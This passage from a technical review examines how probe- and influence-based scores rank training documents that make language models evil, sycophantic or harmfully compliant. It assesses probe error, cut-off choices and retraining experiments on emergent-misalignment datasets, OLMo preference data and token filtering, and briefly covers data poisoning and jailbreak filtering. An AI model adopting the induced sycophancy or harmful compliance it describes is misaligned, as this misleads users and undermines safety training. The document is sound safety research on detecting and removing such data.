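Some tilts are therefore much more harmful than others. If sampling error is equal in all dimensions, $n$ is a random direction and $\sigma_n$ is about as large as the documents' typical variation along any one dimension. A dataset in which only some documents teach flattery probably varies much more than that along $u$, which would put the auditor in the left-hand column. A spurious feature is worse because real documents tend to differ a lot in it. If the documents vary twice as much in their influence on exclamation marks as in their influence on flattery, the exclamation-mark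 probe's scores correlate at only 0.55 with the true influence. Sampling error in real activations falls between these cases, because it is largest in the dimensions with the most variance, and training documents may well differ most in those dimensions too.

The same reasoning applies to the shortcut that sets $M$ to the identity. Since $w^{\top}M = (M^{\top}w)^{\top}$, the shortcut is equivalent to using the direction $w$ instead of $M^{\top}w$. The size of this error differs between documents because $M$ depends on $z$, and the error would remain even with a perfect probe.

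### Flat directions in the loss

The full Concept Influence score avoids this error, but its inverse Hessian can magnify an error in the probe. In weight space, a tilted probe adds a multiple of $J(x')^{\top}n$ to the target gradient. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ then divides each component of the gradient by the curvature $\lambda$ of the loss in that direction. Practitioners add a small constant $\delta$, called damping, to every curvature to avoid dividing by numbers near zero. Kowal and colleagues used a damping of 0.001, so the multiplier $1/(\lambda+\delta)$ is about 1 where the curvature is 1, 500 where it is 0.001, and 1,000 where it is zero.

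Training gradients tend to be small in flat directions, which offsets part of the effect. Suppose that the variance of the training gradients in each direction equals the curvature there, as it would for a model that fits the distribution of its data exactly. The influence from one unit of target gradient then varies across documents in proportion to

$$\frac{\sqrt{\lambda}}{\lambda+\delta},$$

which is about 1 at a curvature of 1 and reaches its maximum of 15.8 at a curvature of 0.001. In the worst arrangement, the gradient for the true concept lies where the curvature is 1 and the gradient for the error lies where it is 0.001. A probe only 13 degrees off, such as the one built from 10,000 texts per class, would then give scores with a correlation below 0.3 with the true influence. In the opposite arrangement the error would hardly matter.

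Flat directions are common in neural networks. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) reports that most eigenvalues of the Hessian, which measure the curvature of the loss, are close to zero, and calls this a considerable source of error. In experiments on an image model, the smallest eigenvalue was about −5, so a damping of 0.0001 was too small to make the exact Hessian safe to invert. Most recent work therefore uses an approximation without negative eigenvalues.

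Errors in the Hessian grow in the same way. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) proves that, for noise with no preferred direction, the variance of the result along an eigenvector is proportional to $1/\lambda^2$. The paper's method keeps only the directions with the largest curvature. In a translation dataset with deliberately mislabelled sentence pairs, it found the mislabelled pairs with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.85 when it used the same number of random directions.

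However, discarding the flat directions can make influence scores less accurate. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared influence scores with the results of retraining on two small image datasets. Restricting the calculation to high-curvature directions made the predictions clearly worse. The flat directions contain information about which examples matter, so an auditor can't cut them out to remove probe error without losing that information.

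It is also unclear how much a more accurate Hessian helps with language models. Wang and colleagues improved the inverse-Hessian step and usually got better predictions of retraining. Hong and Mlodozeniec (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, found that better approximations consistently gave better scores in a controlled classification task. But *Under the Influence* (2026), which evaluates influence functions for language models, reports no clear gain from a standard correction to the eigenvalues. Kowal and colleagues make a further approximation to save memory, including the model's attention layers but not its feed-forward layers. They also tested the effect of skipping layers. Scores from every fifth or sixth layer usually had a correlation above 0.9 with scores from all of them, but only 0.6 to 0.7 on two of their datasets.

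Setting $H$ to the identity discards the curvature information but avoids magnifying the probe's error. This could be worthwhile when the probe is poor, although none of these studies tested it.

### Removal and retraining on four datasets

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on datasets that cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example starts to behave badly in general. They used four datasets, one each for extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, and wrong solutions to school maths problems from the GSM8K collection. Half of the examples in each dataset were misaligned and the rest were benign.

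They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset, and a language model rated the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100 for evil and for sycophancy. For the gradient-based scores, the test texts were the fine-tuned model's highest-rated answers. They ranked the training examples with each of the four scores, removed the top-ranked ones, and repeated the training and ratings. They also trained models on only the top-ranked examples, which should make the trait stronger.

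For the concept "evil" in Qwen, Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10 to 20 percent of examples could produce a more evil model than training on all of them. With insecure code, Kowal and colleagues measured an evil score of about 1 after training on the full dataset and about 10 after training on the selected part. The labels "misaligned" and "benign" therefore don't capture large differences between examples.

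The probe-based method and ordinary influence functions used the same kind of inverse Hessian and the same training gradients, and differed only in their target. Any error in the probe directions seems to have done less damage here than the incidental wording of the test answers.

Plain projection sometimes failed completely on the maths dataset. In one of the dataset's misaligned examples, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, but the solution doubles 48 instead of halving it to get a total of 144. Nothing in this text looks evil, so there is no obvious reason for its activation to lie along an "evil" direction, even if training on such answers makes a model worse. Plain projection measures what a document resembles, which here was a poor predictor of what a model learned from it. Projection difference could do well on this dataset, but it was less reliable than the gradient-based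 scores.

The scores that take less compute performed better in several other cases. For sycophancy in Qwen, projection difference was the best method on the opinions and medical datasets. Kowal and colleagues suggest that this is because the model was already somewhat sycophantic, with a score of about 5, so subtracting its own answers helped find the examples that would make it more sycophantic. In Llama, the probe-based methods generally beat ordinary influence functions for both traits, and plain projection did especially well for sycophancy on the same two datasets. A probe score also beat gradient-based attribution in Goodfire's audit of OLMo. One Llama comparison isn't very informative, because the insecure code didn't make that model misaligned.

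### When the scores agree

Plain projection, projection difference and Concept Influence mostly correlated more strongly with one another than the two projection scores did with ordinary influence functions. Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions correlated at 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the datasets, with the medical dataset as an exception. Even at 0.45, the two scores share only about 20 percent of their variance, so changing the target changed the attribution a lot.

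Agreement between the three probe-based scores is weak confirmation, because all three use the same $w$ and therefore the same wrong part $n$. If the probe partly detects exclamation marks, all three scores will tend to pick documents with exclamation marks.

Kowal and colleagues used dictionary features to see what kinds of documents each method ranked highly. Their test answer gave violent advice about revenge and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. Ordinary influence functions highly ranked groups of documents about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept Influence highly ranked groups about slavery and race relations, conspiracy theories and crime. Removing whole groups according to the Concept Influence ranking reduced evil more effectively.

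These groups are closer to the trait, but they are still topics. In this dataset, nearly all the documents that activated the features came from the misaligned half. In a dataset with ordinary history lessons, a direction that partly measures talk of slavery would give those lessons high scores too. Kowal and colleagues also report that the top group's influence was nearly 2,000 times as large under Concept Influence as under the ordinary method. That ratio means little because Concept Influence measures a change in an activation, while the ordinary method measures a change in a loss.

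### Influence and removal

Even with an error-free probe direction, an influence score can be a poor guide to the effect of removing a document, because it estimates the effect of slightly changing the document's weight. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for training examples that affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They measured influence on the probability of suitable refusals to 300 such questions, without using a probe. In four models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters, they took the 2.5 percent of examples with the highest or lowest influence scores and deleted them or doubled their weight. The effects were unstable and sometimes the opposite of those expected from the scores.

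The ranking identified examples that mattered, but the scores poorly predicted the effect of deleting them. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the answers in the selected examples, the model's behaviour changed consistently, and by much more than when they rewrote random examples.

Kowal and colleagues had an easier task, because half of each dataset was misaligned and they could remove a large share of the data. An auditor looking for a few harmful documents in a mostly harmless dataset has a task closer to the one Luo and colleagues studied.

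### A real dataset

Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, where only a few percent of the entries are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of the English conversations raised its score on a test of multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3.

They then kept only the documents that each method ranked as safest. Plain projection gave the best result. With 5 percent of the data, the model again scored 67 on the conversation test and had an evil score of 0.8. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions when they kept more than 10 percent of the data. It did slightly worse when they kept very little, but the difference was within the error bars.

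The crudest score beat the one with the best theoretical justification and used a twentieth of the compute. Part of the improvement in safety may come from training on less data, which leaves a model closer to its starting score of 0.5. Comparing methods at the same dataset size avoids this problem, but the evil scores then differ by less than two points on a scale of 100. The result also concerns the safe end of the ranking, and a probe needs much less accuracy to pick 5 percent of documents that are almost certainly harmless than to find the few that do the most harm.

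Overall, these results fit the assumptions behind the shortcuts. Plain projection worked when the harmful documents looked like the behaviour, but failed when they taught it indirectly.

### Different probes for the same concept

If a tilt in the probe direction matters in practice, two probes for the same concept should sometimes lead to different training examples. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) found this in an early study of image models, *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*. They trained a small image classifier, ResNet-18, on a tenth of ImageNet, fitted probes for snakes, and used TRAK, another gradient-based attribution method, to find the training images that mattered most for the probes' predictions.

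Ordinary probes on the deeper layers ranked images of whole snakes at the top. With sparse probes, which can use only a few neurons, almost all the images at both ends of the ranking had a honeycomb-like texture resembling snake scales. Sparse probes with different numbers of neurons gave very similar results, so an auditor who had tried only sparse probes might have concluded that the network learned about snakes from honeycombs. The sparse probes were also less accurate, so the study doesn't show that equally accurate probes would give such different results.

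Konz and colleagues then removed up to 10,000 of the top images and retrained the network. New probes detected the concepts as well as the original ones had. They concluded that the network learns a concept from many examples rather than a few special ones. But they only tested whether a probe could still detect the concept, which is a much weaker requirement than a change in the network's behaviour. They studied two concepts, and the test set for one of them had only 20 images.

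*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses data attribution to look for unsafe texts in the training data of language models. The method compares each training text with a target, which is a small set of unsafe examples. A later version of the work, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, explains that this target can be wrong because unsafe texts also contain harmless material, such as the word "the" or a true statement about chemistry. These neutral tokens contribute to the target along with the dangerous ones.

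The resulting tilt can be large. Suppose 10 percent of the tokens in the target carry the unsafe content and the rest all point in one perpendicular direction with equal strength. The average then has a component of 0.1 along the unsafe direction and 0.9 along the neutral one, so its cosine with the direction the auditor wants is 0.11. This is an extreme case, because real neutral tokens vary and would partly cancel.

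Pan and colleagues remove this noise from both the target and the training texts, which made data attribution significantly better at filtering jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and at detecting gender bias. These results are about finding unsafe documents, not predicting the effect of removing them, and they don't show how much of the improvement came from cleaning the target and how much from cleaning the training texts.

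A difference-of-means probe avoids part of this problem because neutral content that both groups share cancels when the means are subtracted. But the training documents still contain neutral tokens. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) similarly found that distracting tokens lower attribution performance, and got better results by scoring each document only on its highest-scoring tokens.

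## What does a noisy score do to the choice of data to remove?

An auditor who deletes documents by their probe scores can lose harmless documents and keep harmful ones. Suppose every document with the concept in the running example is harmful, and the auditor deletes all 5,850 documents the probe flags. This removes 900 of the 1,000 harmful documents, along with 4,950 harmless ones. Recall, the share of harmful documents that are deleted, is 90 percent, and precision, the share of deleted documents that are harmful, is 15 percent.

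Reading a sample of flagged documents is enough to estimate precision. Estimating recall also requires labels for some unflagged documents, and only about 1 in 940 of those is harmful.

A precision of 15 percent may be acceptable, because the auditor loses only 5 percent of the harmless data, and deleting 5,850 documents at random would remove only about 59 harmful ones. Filters in real use can be imprecise too. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that had 98 percent recall but 44 percent precision, and that removed more than 8 percent of the training data. If its precision was the same on the training data, the filter deleted harmless text amounting to at least 4.5 percent of the dataset.

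Precision gets much worse when harmful documents are rarer. If the dataset held only 100, the same probe would flag 90 of them and 4,995 harmless documents, for a precision of 1.8 percent.

### Where to put the cut-off

Suppose that the probe's scores follow a normal distribution in each group, with the same spread. The two error rates then imply that the group means are 2.93 standard deviations apart, which is enough to work out what other cut-offs would do:

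| Share of harmless documents flagged | Harmful documents removed (of 1,000) | Harmless documents removed (of 99,000) | Precision | Chance that a document at the cut-off is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 981 | 19,800 | 4.7% | 0.16% |
| 5% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 726 | 990 | 42% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 435 | 99 | 81% | 54% |

The best cut-off depends on the costs of the two mistakes. Let $C_{\text{keep}}$ be the cost of keeping a harmful document and $C_{\text{lose}}$ the cost of deleting a harmless one. If a document has probability $p$ of being harmful, keeping it costs $p\,C_{\text{keep}}$ on average and deleting it costs $(1-p)\,C_{\text{lose}}$. Deleting is cheaper when

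$$p > \frac{C_{\text{lose}}}{C_{\text{lose}} + C_{\text{keep}}}.$$

This rule applies to each document separately, so the last column of the table matters more than the precision. At the 5 percent cut-off, removing the whole list does as much good as harm if keeping a harmful document is 5.5 times as bad as losing a harmless one. But the last documents to make the list have only a 1.7 percent chance of being harmful, so removing them is worthwhile only if the ratio is at least 58. An auditor who thinks the ratio is about 8 should use the 1 percent cut-off, even though it leaves 274 harmful documents in the data.

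The best cut-off also depends on the base rate. If a tenth of the documents were harmful, every score would imply a higher probability of harm, and with a cost ratio of 58, the auditor should lower the cut-off until the probe flags about 20 percent of the harmless documents.

The rule needs probabilities calibrated for the dataset being audited. It also assumes that each harmful document adds a fixed amount of harm, however many others remain, which is often false.

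### Removing the top of a ranking

Documents usually differ in how much they contribute to a behaviour. Let $Y$ be a document's true contribution and $W$ its score, both scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that they are jointly normal with correlation $r$. The average contribution of documents with a given score is then $rW$. If the auditor removes the top fraction $q$, which means every document with a score above some value $t$, the average contribution of the removed documents is

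$$E[Y \mid W > t] = r\,E[W \mid W > t] = r\cdot\frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{q\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

For the top 10 percent, $t$ is 1.28 and the average is $1.755r$ standard deviations, compared with zero for random removal. A perfect ranking has $r = 1$, so the noisy ranking exceeds random removal by $r$ times as much as a perfect ranking does, whatever fraction the auditor removes.

Noise in the score therefore hurts a ranking less than a regression. With classical error, the correlation between the score and the true concept is the square root of the reliability. A reliability of 0.6 shrinks a regression slope by 40 percent but lowers $r$ by only 23 percent. However, $r$ also depends on the correlation between the true concept and a document's contribution. If that correlation is 0.5, $r$ is about 0.39 at this reliability, and a perfect probe would raise it only to 0.5.

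The formula can be far off when the harm is concentrated in a few documents. In the running example, a perfect ranking would place all 1,000 harmful documents at the top. With the normal scores above, the probe's top 1,000 would include about 607 of them. After subtracting from both counts the 10 that random removal would catch, the probe achieves 60 percent of the perfect result. But the correlation between score and harm is 0.28, so the formula gives 28 percent.

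### Why the top scores are too high

The highest-scoring documents tend to have overestimated scores, for the same reason that the largest estimated effects among many dictionary features tend to be too large.

If scores are normal and the error is classical, documents that score $W$ above the mean have true values that average only $\lambda W$ above it, where $\lambda$ is the reliability. Among 100,000 documents, the highest score would be about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, and with a reliability of 0.6, about 1.8 of those would be error.

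This matters if the auditor uses the scores to forecast the effect of removal. If they are influence scores with a reliability of 0.6, the scores of the removed documents would overstate their total effect, relative to average documents, by two thirds, even if the true effects simply add up.

Shrinking every score by the same factor corrects such a forecast but doesn't change the ranking. The ranking becomes less accurate when some documents have noisier scores than others. Short documents, for example, tend to have noisier scores because they have fewer tokens to average over. Suppose that long and short documents have the same distribution of true values, with a variance of 1, but the error variance is 0.25 for long documents and 4 for short ones. A short document is then about 25 times as likely as a long one to score above 3. But among documents that score exactly 3, the average true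 value is 2.4 for long ones and only 0.6 for short ones. The auditor would delete mostly short documents, and many of them would be harmless. Multiplying each score by the reliability for its kind of document before ranking would reduce this problem.

### What a spurious feature does to the dataset

A spurious feature causes errors mostly on one kind of document. For the probe built from flattering texts full of exclamation marks, flattery raises the score by 3.2 standard deviations and exclamation marks raise it by 1.8. Suppose 20 percent of the training documents are full of exclamation marks, whether or not they flatter, and the auditor sets the cut-off so that the probe flags 5 percent of harmless documents overall.

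The auditor then deletes 4,950 harmless documents, as before, but about 4,500 of them have exclamation marks. The auditor therefore loses 23 percent of the harmless documents with exclamation marks and 0.5 percent of those without. The probe also misses about 206 of the 1,000 flattering documents, only one or two of which have exclamation marks.

A model retrained on the remaining data would probably write more soberly, but it would have learned flattery from the sober examples. If the auditor's test counts effusive writing as sycophancy, it could show a large improvement even though much of the flattery remains.

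The same arithmetic applies if the spurious feature is a topic or a dialect. *Gradient Routing* (2024) notes that automated toxicity filters can exclude valuable content from marginalized groups. An overall false-alarm rate doesn't show whether some kinds of document are wrongly flagged more often than others, so an auditor needs to compare the rates for each kind.

Sometimes the harmless documents that look most like the harmful ones are also the most useful. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attribution methods could find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. The methods did substantially worse when the harmless data included refusals of toxic requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in style. Developers add such refusals to make models safer, so a filter that confuses them with unsafe answers could delete the examples that teach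 a model to refuse.

### Why removing most of the documents may not remove the behaviour

Recall measures the share of harmful documents that the filter catches, but the auditor's goal is to change the model's behaviour. Jiao and colleagues found that adding a set of unsafe examples to the training data made models behave unsafely more often, even though the examples were less than 1 percent of the data. The 100 harmful documents left in the running example are only about 0.1 percent, but they could still affect the model's behaviour if it takes few examples to learn.

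For example, suppose that with $n$ harmful documents in the training data, the behaviour reaches a fraction $n/(n+50)$ of its maximum. With 1,000 documents, it reaches 95 percent. Removing 90 percent of them would leave 100 documents, and the behaviour would still reach 67 percent of its maximum, a reduction of only 30 percent.

Influence scores don't solve this problem, because each one estimates the effect of removing a single document while all the others stay in place. If a hundred documents teach the same thing, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each gets a low score, but removing all of them could change a lot. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) proves that the effect of deleting a group, averaged over random training sets, equals the sum of the individual influences plus a residual. The sum is therefore a good estimate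 of that average effect only when the residual is small.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested this on logistic regression with five datasets. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups, mostly of similar examples, each containing 0.25 to 25 percent of the training data. They then compared the predicted effect of removing each group with the actual effect, measured by retraining without it. Predicted and actual effects ranked the groups similarly, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but the predicted effects could be far off in size and were usually too small.

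A calculation with a single weight shows where the underestimate comes from. The influence function divides the group's gradient $g$ by the curvature $K$ of the loss over the full dataset. Once the group is gone, only the curvature of the remaining data holds the weight in place:

$$\text{predicted shift} = \frac{g}{K}, \qquad \text{actual shift} \approx \frac{g}{K - K_S},$$

where $K_S$ is the group's share of the curvature. If the group supplied half the curvature, the real shift is about twice the prediction. Koh and colleagues found that the second formula, with matrices in place of single numbers, was accurate on their datasets. They also constructed cases in which the predicted and actual effects don't line up, so the high correlations aren't guaranteed.

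The predictions were not reliably too small for groups whose removal lowers the loss on a test example, which is often the kind of group an auditor is looking for. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term that helps explain the difference. If $f$ is the test loss, $N$ the number of training examples and $u_S$ the sum of the weight shifts for the examples in group $S$, removing the group changes the loss by about

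$$\frac{1}{N}\nabla f^{\top}u_S + \frac{1}{2N^2}\,u_S^{\top}H_f\,u_S.$$

The first term is the usual sum of influences. The second contains one interaction for every pair of examples and depends on $H_f$, the curvature of the test loss. When the test loss curves upward in every direction, the second term can't be negative, so the usual sum overstates the benefit of removing harmful data and understates the harm of removing useful data.

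If the examples are similar, the second term grows with the square of the group's size. Suppose each of 100 near-duplicates has an influence of −1, and each interaction is 0.01. The sum predicts that the loss will drop by 100. The second term is half of 100 × 100 × 0.01, or 50, which halves the predicted drop. For 10 of the duplicates, the correction is only 5 percent. But when a probe supplies the target, $f$ is a concept score, not a loss. Its curvature can have either sign, so the direction of the error is unknown.

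Heo and colleagues compared their estimate with retraining for groups of very similar examples, in each of six combinations of dataset and small model. The ordinary sum ranked the groups well in some combinations but had almost no correlation with the true effects in others. The new term improved the rank correlation in all six, by up to 0.67.

They also used influence scores to choose 5 percent of a pool of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. Models trained on the examples with the highest individual scores averaged 57.3 on seven tests, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 66.9 for selection with the interaction term. On grade-school maths problems, selection by individual scores led to a result of 19 percent, compared with 47 percent for random selection. Examples with high individual scores tend to resemble one another, so the training set is repetitive. This experiment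 selected useful data instead of removing harmful data, but a removal list made from individual scores could be just as repetitive. It might remove many examples of one kind of flattery and leave other kinds in place.

A group's total influence score can also hide differences among its documents. If a source has 50 documents that each raise sycophancy by 1 and 50 that each lower it by 1, its total is zero, and an auditor who compares sources by their totals would not remove any of them. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) suggest reporting half the variance of the individual influence scores alongside the total. In their experiments, the total tended to be less accurate for groups whose individual scores varied more. They measured accuracy against a mathematical approximation of the effect of removal, not ordinary retraining.

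### Pretraining on filtered tokens

Few experiments measure how a filter's errors affect the trained model. In the most extensive, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to stop language models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of related subjects such as biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. For some models, a filter removed whole medical documents from the training data. For others, it excluded individual medical tokens from the loss, and in some cases also replaced them with a placeholder.

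The filter was a linear probe on the activations of a separate small model that reads text in both directions. To label the probe's training data, Rathi and Radford found 600 dictionary features whose descriptions concerned medicine and marked a token as medical if at least two of them were unusually high. They required two because of feature splitting and the uneven quality of the descriptions. Tokens next to a marked one needed only one active feature.

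For the largest models, replacing medical tokens had the same effect on medical text as cutting training compute by a factor of more than 7,000, while removing documents was equivalent to a factor of about 30. The document classifier nevertheless had the higher F1 score on its own test, 0.94 compared with 0.89 for the token classifier. The scores measure different tasks, and a document classifier can correctly label a page as non-medical but still let through the few medical sentences on it. An auditor therefore can't choose between token and document filtering on classifier accuracy alone. In a separate comparison at 521 million parameters, token filtering also removed less biology knowledge for the same loss of medical knowledge.

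Rathi and Radford then flipped the token classifier's labels at random to add errors. The classifier already disagreed with the dictionary-based labels on 11 percent of tokens. Even a small increase in errors from that level made filtering much less effective, but each further increase did less damage than the one before.

Lowering the cut-off partly made up for a poor classifier. A very aggressive filter removes nearly all the medical text and a lot of other text, but leaves enough for a model to learn from. With enough training compute, this gave a better trade-off between removing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge, although performance on other subjects also fell. This result fits the cost rule, since losing harmless text does little harm when there is plenty of it. The same strategy would be bad for a small fine-tuning dataset in which every example of some skill is needed.

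They also tested whether a good classifier can be trained on a weak classifier's labels. A token classifier built on a larger model made fewer errors than the weak classifier that had labelled its training data, but a document classifier trained the same way did worse than the one that had labelled its data.

These results concern knowledge of a subject, which is easier to recognise in text than the cause of a behaviour. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier detects medical content, but tokens without such content could still build medical ability. The wrong maths solutions that made Kowal and colleagues' models more "evil" are a clear example, and lowering the cut-off wouldn't fix this problem.

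### Containing what the filter misses

Shilov and colleagues studied a method that tolerates missed harmful documents by reserving a small part of the network for the unwanted material. When the model trains on a document labeled "harmful", only the reserved part may change. The method switches off the reserved part for some documents confidently classified as harmless. All other documents train the whole network as usual. After training, the developers set the reserved part to zero.

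The method can work despite missed documents because unlabelled harmful text mostly changes the reserved part anyway, once the labelled text has taught that part to handle such material. The first experiment used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted material. With 20 percent of the Spanish text unlabelled, a 64-million-parameter model trained on 144 million tokens of it without any restriction. After the researchers zeroed the reserved part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7 percent as many. With ordinary filtering, the model learns from everything the filter misses, and even a few missed documents noticeably improved its Spanish.

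Shilov and colleagues also varied both error rates of the simulated classifier. Unless recall was perfect, their method generally removed more of the model's Spanish than filtering did, but it usually left the model slightly worse at English.

A more realistic test removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, using the site's own topic classifier. An ordinary model would need only 5 percent of the training compute to match the biology performance of a model trained without the biology articles, and 1 percent to match a model trained with the masking method. Filtering out medicine, chemistry and environmental articles as well barely reduced biology knowledge further, but it hurt performance on those related subjects as much as losing 67 percent of the training compute would. With the masking method, the equivalent loss was 38 percent on those subjects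 and about 5 percent on general knowledge.

The errors in the Spanish experiment and those that Rathi and Radford added were random, but the documents a probe misses usually share some feature, such as having no exclamation marks. These missed documents might not resemble the labelled examples closely enough to train mainly the reserved part. Neither study tested this.

The two studies also seem to disagree about larger models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective with scale, up to 1.8 billion parameters. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning in which the number of malicious examples needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew, which would mean that larger models need more accurate filters. Both findings can be true, because medicine is a large body of facts and a model learns little of it from a few stray sentences, whereas a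 poisoned example teaches one specific response. Sycophancy could be closer to either case, so an auditor can't assume that the medical results apply to it.

### Weak models as selectors

Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023) report a more optimistic result about weak models in *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*. They studied how to choose a useful part of a dataset using a surrogate, a rough model that predicts the missing labels. In their main experiment on real data, the task was to tell whether a street scene contained a car. They trained surrogates on 1,472 or 14,720 images and used them to select from another 34,345, favouring images the surrogate was uncertain about. They then trained a logistic regression on the selected images with their true labels.

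The weak surrogate selected about as well as the strong one, and better when only 3,434 images were available to select from. Training on the images either surrogate selected gave a lower test error than training on all the images, if the selection kept at least about 40 percent of them. For selections below 30 percent, a mild preference for uncertain images worked much better than taking only the most uncertain ones.

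However, a weak probe may not be good enough for removing harmful data. If a surrogate misses one informative street scene, a similar one can take its place, but a harmful document that a probe misses stays in the training set. Kolossov and colleagues' basic error formula also assumes that, with unlimited data, the selected examples would lead to the same best model as the full dataset, whereas an auditor removes data so that training leads to a different model.

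## What happened when people filtered data with probes and retrained?

Retraining a model on the filtered data shows whether the probe ranked documents well enough to change the model. Several groups have tested this on language models. Filtering cut a behaviour by more than half in some tests but did no better than deleting documents at random in others.

### Choosing training data with persona vectors

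A persona vector is a difference-of-means probe direction for a character trait, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make up facts. An automated procedure builds it from a description of the trait, using prompts that bring out the trait or its opposite.

The researchers who introduced persona vectors built a range of fine-tuning datasets that gave models unwanted traits. They projected each dataset's answers and the model's own answers onto a trait's vector, and the difference predicted well which datasets would make the model more evil, sycophantic or likely to make things up. This was a fairly easy test, because datasets built to produce a trait differ much more from one another than the documents in an ordinary dataset do.

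A harder test used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public collection of real chatbot conversations. The researchers picked the conversations with the highest projection differences, those with the lowest, and a random group, and fine-tuned a model on each. The model trained on the high group showed more of the trait than the one trained on the random group, and the model trained on the low group usually showed less. This held even after a language model had filtered out the conversations that openly showed the trait, so the persona vector detected something the filter had missed.

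However, these models trained only on the selected conversations, whereas an auditor removes the selected documents and trains on the rest. Suppose that contributions to the trait are normally distributed, as in the earlier ranking example, and that the trait depends on the average contribution of the training documents. If the probe's scores have a correlation of $r$ with these contributions, training on only the top-scoring 10 percent raises the average by $1.755r$ standard deviations. Removing the same 10 percent lowers the average by $0.195r$ standard deviations, a ninth as much. A probe that does well in a selection test can therefore have hardly any visible effect in a removal test.

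Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, using influence scores instead of a probe. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Afterward, about 45 percent of its answers to a set of test questions were misaligned. Training on only the most influential tenth of the examples gave a rate about 20 percentage points higher than training on a random tenth. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate by about 5 points. The formula predicts that the first effect is five times as large as the second, and in the experiment it was about four times.

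### Preference pairs in OLMo 2

Goodfire's audit tested removal on a real preference dataset, and the choice of behaviour probably helped it succeed. Xiao and Aranguri built the probe from 150 requests, selected from 8,000 written by xAI's language model Grok 4. They selected requests where only the later version of OLMo 2 complied, and where that version gave a harmless answer once the formatting instruction was removed. The probe was therefore built entirely from cases in which preference training had introduced the behaviour.

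They also checked the probe direction before using it, by adding it to the earlier model's activations. This made the model comply with harmful requests, but only when the request included a formatting instruction. The result is evidence that the direction affects the behaviour, which accurate detection alone would not show.

At the smallest removal size, the language-model judge and the gradient-based method both reduced the behaviour more than the probe did. The probe was the best method at 30,000 pairs, about 8 percent of the dataset, where it reduced the behaviour by 63 percent. Its ranking of the pairs was therefore better overall than at the very top.

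Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those 30,000 pairs reduced the behaviour by 78 percent. Xiao and Aranguri take this as a sign that many of the pairs had the wrong answer marked as preferred, and the highest-ranked examples support that reading. But the larger reduction is weaker evidence about the behaviour's cause than it seems, because a swapped pair teaches the model to refuse and so can suppress harmful compliance learned from other pairs.

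A third intervention removed all the answers written by four suspect models, out of the 20 language models that had written answers for the dataset. The researchers dropped every pair that contained one of those answers. The best result was an 84 percent reduction, but this intervention probably removed far more data than the others. If the 20 models had contributed equally and each pair came from two different models, it would have removed about 37 percent of the pairs. The researchers tried four ways of ranking the models, and each gave a different set of four, so the result doesn't show that four particular models were responsible.

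The side effects were small. Removing pairs did not noticeably affect maths or instruction-following, while swapping them slightly lowered maths performance. Both changes made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. The main test used 120 requests in one narrow format, and a check with more varied instructions used only 10.

### Assistant habits in OLMo 3

In a post on the Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee describe a much less successful attempt to filter data for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. To make retraining practical, they used 1 percent of OLMo 3's fine-tuning data, about 25,000 examples. They also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They started from a version of OLMo 3 7B that had been through mid-training, a stage with 100 billion tokens that concentrated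 on maths, code, instruction-following and reasoning.

They chose seven behaviours that seemed to increase during fine-tuning:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning politically liberal
- giving answers friendly to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

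Rosser and Lee used four methods to score every training document for each behaviour. The first was a logistic regression probe, trained on answers that a larger OLMo model had written to show either a lot of the behaviour or none. The second was a language-model judge. The third, adapted from Goodfire's work, measured how far fine-tuning had moved a document's activation along the behaviour's direction. The fourth was EK-FAC, a common way to approximate influence functions. Rosser and Lee then removed the highest-scoring 10 or 25 percent of documents, retrained, and scored the new model's answers to 100 questions per behaviour.

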